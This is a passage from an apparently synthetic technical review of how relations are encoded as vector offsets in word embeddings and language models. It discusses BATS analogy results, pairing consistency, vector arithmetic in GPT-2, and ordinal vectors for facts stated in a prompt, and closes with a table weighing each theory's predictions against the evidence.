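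Fournier and colleagues therefore measured offsets directly, in two ways. The first is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation's word pairs. The second, the pairing consistency score, measures how much the correct pairing matters. They shuffled the second words of the pairs, so that "France" might go with "Tokyo", and computed the cosines again. The score is the probability that a random cosine from the true pairs is higher than a random one from the shuffled pairs. It is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference and 1 if every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

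They used BATS, which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. BATS has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, ten of each of four types:

- inflection, such as "student" and "students"
- derivation, which forms new words, such as "create" and "recreate"
- encyclopedic facts, such as "Athens" and "Greece"
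- word meaning, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "car" and "engine".

BATS is much harder than the mixed question set. The same GloVe embeddings scored 80.4% on the mixed set but only 28.5% on BATS.

The table gives Fournier and colleagues' results for word2vec embeddings trained on Google News.

| Type | Average cosine | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Accuracy | Accuracy with question words allowed |
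|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| encyclopedic facts | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| word meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Offsets from the same relation are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Even for inflection, the cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, close to the 75 degrees implied by Arora and colleagues' measurements. The offsets are still more parallel than chance would predict. The average cosine was zero for random word pairs, and the offsets of true pairs were more parallel than those of shuffled pairs for all four types of relation.

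For encyclopedic facts, most of the shared direction remains when the word pairs are shuffled, so it comes mainly from the two categories of words being in different parts of the embedding space. Accuracy on these relations rose slightly when the question words were allowed as answers, probably because one of them can be correct. The answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the usual rule excludes.

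### Do the right relations have consistent offsets?

The attribute model predicts that offsets are most regular when a relation changes one attribute and the change affects every word's neighbours in the same way. Inflection comes closest to this, and it had the highest pairing consistency in five of the six sets of embeddings that Fournier and colleagues tested. Derivation scored higher in the sixth, GPT-2's token embeddings. In all six, both grammatical types, inflection and derivation, scored above both semantic types.

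This ranking supports the model less than it seems to. Fournier and colleagues note that relations whose paired words are more similar also have higher pairing consistency. Inflected forms of a word are usually very similar, so the ranking could partly reflect similarity.

Accuracy also varies a lot within inflection. Gladkova and colleagues reduced a PMI table to 1,000 dimensions and got 71% on both regular plurals and pairs like "follow" and "following". They got only 37% on pairs like "follow" and "follows", and 20% on pairs like "following" and "follows". If the first two verb relations had exactly constant offsets, the third would too, because its offset is the difference between theirs. The low score on the third suggests that the errors in the first two offsets add up.

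In derivation, offsets can differ even when the rule is simple. Adding "re-" to a verb usually means doing something again. Rogers and colleagues added the offsets from ten pairs, such as "apply" and "reapply", to "marry". If the offset were constant, all ten sums would be the same point. Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" led to "remarry". The others led to "marries", "marrying", "eloped", "betrothed" and "fiancée". Rogers and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect "re-" to change every verb's contexts by the same amount. In the attribute model's terms, the prefix interacts with the verb.

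Many encyclopedic relations, such as those from countries to languages, people to nationalities and things to colours, cannot have constant offsets because several words share an answer. Their low pairing consistency fits the algebra. Linzen's result for US cities also fits, since accuracy fell from 69% for finding a city's state to 17% for the reverse. However, accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, where each country has one capital, so a drop like this doesn't by itself show that a relation is many-to-one.

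Accuracy on encyclopedic facts varies widely by relation. In Gladkova and colleagues' 1,000-dimensional embeddings, it was 77% for capitals, 28% for languages, 25% for male and female words and 0% for animals and their shelters. The attribute model doesn't obviously explain why accuracy was so much lower for gender than for capitals.

Word-meaning relations had the lowest accuracy. The theories predict this because synonyms and opposites are symmetric, many words share a category, and a whole has several parts. Opposites such as "up" and "down" had the highest accuracy in this group, at 33%, probably because they appear in similar contexts and so their vectors lie close together.

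Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared parallelograms with people's judgments of how similar two relations are. They found that parallelograms capture some semantic relations better than others, and attributed part of the failure to geometric constraints that apply to any vector space.

### Added vectors in language models

GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so Fournier and colleagues' results for its tokens also test its unembeddings. Pairing consistency was 0.651 for inflection and 0.732 for derivation, but only 0.513 for encyclopedic facts and 0.508 for word meaning. Pairing consistency is a stricter test than Park and colleagues' comparison of concept directions in LLaMA-2 with random word pairs, because that comparison cannot show whether a shared direction comes only from the two categories of words occupying separate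 regions.

A layer inside a language model could apply a relation by adding an offset to the residual stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for this in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They used the unembedding vectors to find the model's most probable token after each layer. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" in several middle layers and then abruptly became "Warsaw". A feed-forward network, a part of each layer that processes one position at a time, caused the change by adding a vector.

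They saved that vector and tried it in a context unrelated to capitals. A repeating list of random words ending in "China" led the model to predict "China" next. They then replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector. Across countries, this raised the right capital's average rank from about tenth to third and made it the top prediction 21.3% of the time. Similar vectors made the right word the top prediction 53.5% of the time for capitalizing a word and 7.8% of the time for forming the past tense. In GPT-J, a larger model, only the capitalization vector worked well.

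This is evidence that one vector can work for many words, but the experiment has the same weakness as the analogy test. It does not distinguish an offset that maps each country to its own capital from a vector that makes all capital cities more probable. The second kind of vector would also promote "Beijing" when the residual stream already represents China, since Beijing is the capital most closely associated with China.

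Merullo and colleagues studied six more relations without adding saved vectors, checking only whether the top token changed from the question word to the answer partway through the model. This change appeared for adding "un-" to adjectives and for third-person verbs, which are one-to-one, but not for an animal's category, a person's nationality or a country's language, where several words can share an answer. This matches the algebra. The exception is noun plurals, which are one-to-one and do well in word embeddings but showed the pattern only some of the time.

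### Linear maps and word frequency

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single affine map, Ws + b, could approximate how a model gets from a subject's vector s to its answer. This is less restrictive than a constant offset, which is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. A good affine map is not evidence for a constant offset, since W could be a rotation, for example.

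Researchers fitted a map for each of 24 factual relations in two OLMo models and GPT-J, whose training data are public. They tested each map by using it to edit a subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. It averaged above 90% for relations whose pairs appeared together at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B.

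These thresholds held at every stage of training the researchers checked. But a model can answer correctly about a relation without such a map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, while edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The stars and constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

The correlation doesn't show that direct co-occurrence creates the linear structure. Success also correlated with how common the subjects (0.66) and answers (0.59) were on their own. Chiang and colleagues found that most analogies in word embeddings still held when they removed sentences containing both words of a pair. Merullo and colleagues did not run that experiment on language models.

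### Relations stated in the prompt

A model can't learn from word statistics who eats what in a story it has just read. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied such relations in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models read short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou then measured how the vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, and averaged the change over many lists. This average is the "ordinal vector" from the first fact to the second.

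The change was nearly the same for new names. Its cosine with the ordinal vector averaged 0.93 in Qwen, 0.88 in Gemma and 0.92 in Llama, far above the 0.51 that Arora and colleagues found between word offsets and their shared direction. When Zhou reversed the order of the facts, the ordinal vector nearly reversed too, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. The direction therefore depends on the order of the facts, not on the names.

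Another test separated the order of facts from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the models' vectors were closer to the average for the second fact than to that for the third in at least 96% of cases.

Zhou also added ordinal vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. If a list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding the vector from the first fact to the second should make the model answer "amaranth" when asked about Petra. Qwen gave the intended answer 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length succeeded at most 0.01% of the time.

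These offsets are the most consistent in any of the tests, but they lead from one position in a list to another, not from a person to a food. The model then retrieves the answer from the fact at the new position. The offset from one fact to the next is not constant, because the later positions are closer together than the earlier ones. A vector measured on "eats" worked almost as well for five other relations as their own vectors did, but only after Zhou adjusted its length, so the relations share a direction.

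None of the derivations predicts this result. The word-embedding theories start from fixed co-occurrence counts. The theorems about next-token prediction cover only the last layer, but Zhou's vectors come from the middle of the network. In an OLMo model, the organization by order appeared early in training, before the model could answer the questions reliably.

### What does a test of linearity establish?

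Researchers test linearity by looking for shared directions, by fitting probes or by adding steering vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* argues that a claim of linearity is only well defined for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, for example, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A failed test may therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong feature.

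The survey also distinguishes the strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from the weak one, that some are. Circular representations of weekdays count against the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, because a failure for one feature or model doesn't rule out linear directions for the others. The theories of offsets are easier to test because they predict which relations should be regular and explain why.

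In the table below, "contradicted" applies to the prediction together with its assumptions. The ratio theorem, for example, is still true, but real text and real embeddings do not meet its conditions.

| Prediction | Theory and main assumption | Best test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of a relation have the same offset | Ratio theorem: equal probability ratios and an exact fit to PMI | Fournier and colleagues: average cosines of 0.03 to 0.30 by type | Contradicted |
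| Low-dimensional embeddings remove most of the noise in offsets | Random-topic model: noise unrelated to the axes of the space | Arora and colleagues: average cosine of 0.51 with the shared direction | Contradicted; too much noise remains |
| Relations whose pairs have similar csPMI do better on analogies | csPMI theorem: context vectors are scaled copies of embeddings | Ethayarajh and colleagues: correlation of −0.70 across 14 relations | Supported, but word frequency explains the results about as well |
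| {man, queen} is a close paraphrase of {king, woman} | Paraphrase: small or cancelling dependence errors | Fournier and Dunbar: true partners usually ranked in the millions | Contradicted in a small corpus |
| Analogies survive when a relation's own pairs are removed | Attribute model: each attribute affects the whole vocabulary | Chiang and colleagues: average accuracy fell from 59.0% to 52.0% | Supported, by accuracy only |
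| The logarithm of co-occurrence ratios gives better analogies than the raw ratios | Attribute model: attributes have independent effects | Korchinski and colleagues: higher accuracy on Wikipedia | Supported, by accuracy only |
| Relations that change one attribute uniformly have the most consistent offsets | Attribute model: no interactions | Fournier and colleagues: pairing consistency of 0.85 for inflection and 0.54 for word meaning | Supported, but similarity may explain part of it |
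| Symmetric and many-to-one relations have no constant offset | Algebra: distinct words have distinct vectors | Fournier and colleagues: average cosine of 0.03 for word meaning | Supported |
| "Next month" is a rotation | Symmetry: co-occurrence depends only on the time between months | Storan and colleagues: median steps of 31 and 66 degrees, against 30 and 60 predicted | Supported |
| Unembedding offsets for the same concept are parallel | Latent concepts: gradient descent aligns the offsets | Fournier and colleagues: pairing consistency in GPT-2 of 0.65 for inflection and 0.51 for facts | Supported weakly for grammar; close to chance for facts |
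| Unembedding offsets for the same concept also have equal length | Matching log ratios: the same ratio for every pair after every text | None; the cosine tests ignore length | Untested |
| One vector leads from the first stated fact to the second in any list | Ordinal addressing: all contexts share the same positions | Zhou: intended answers in 36% to 84% of cases | Supported, most clearly in Qwen |
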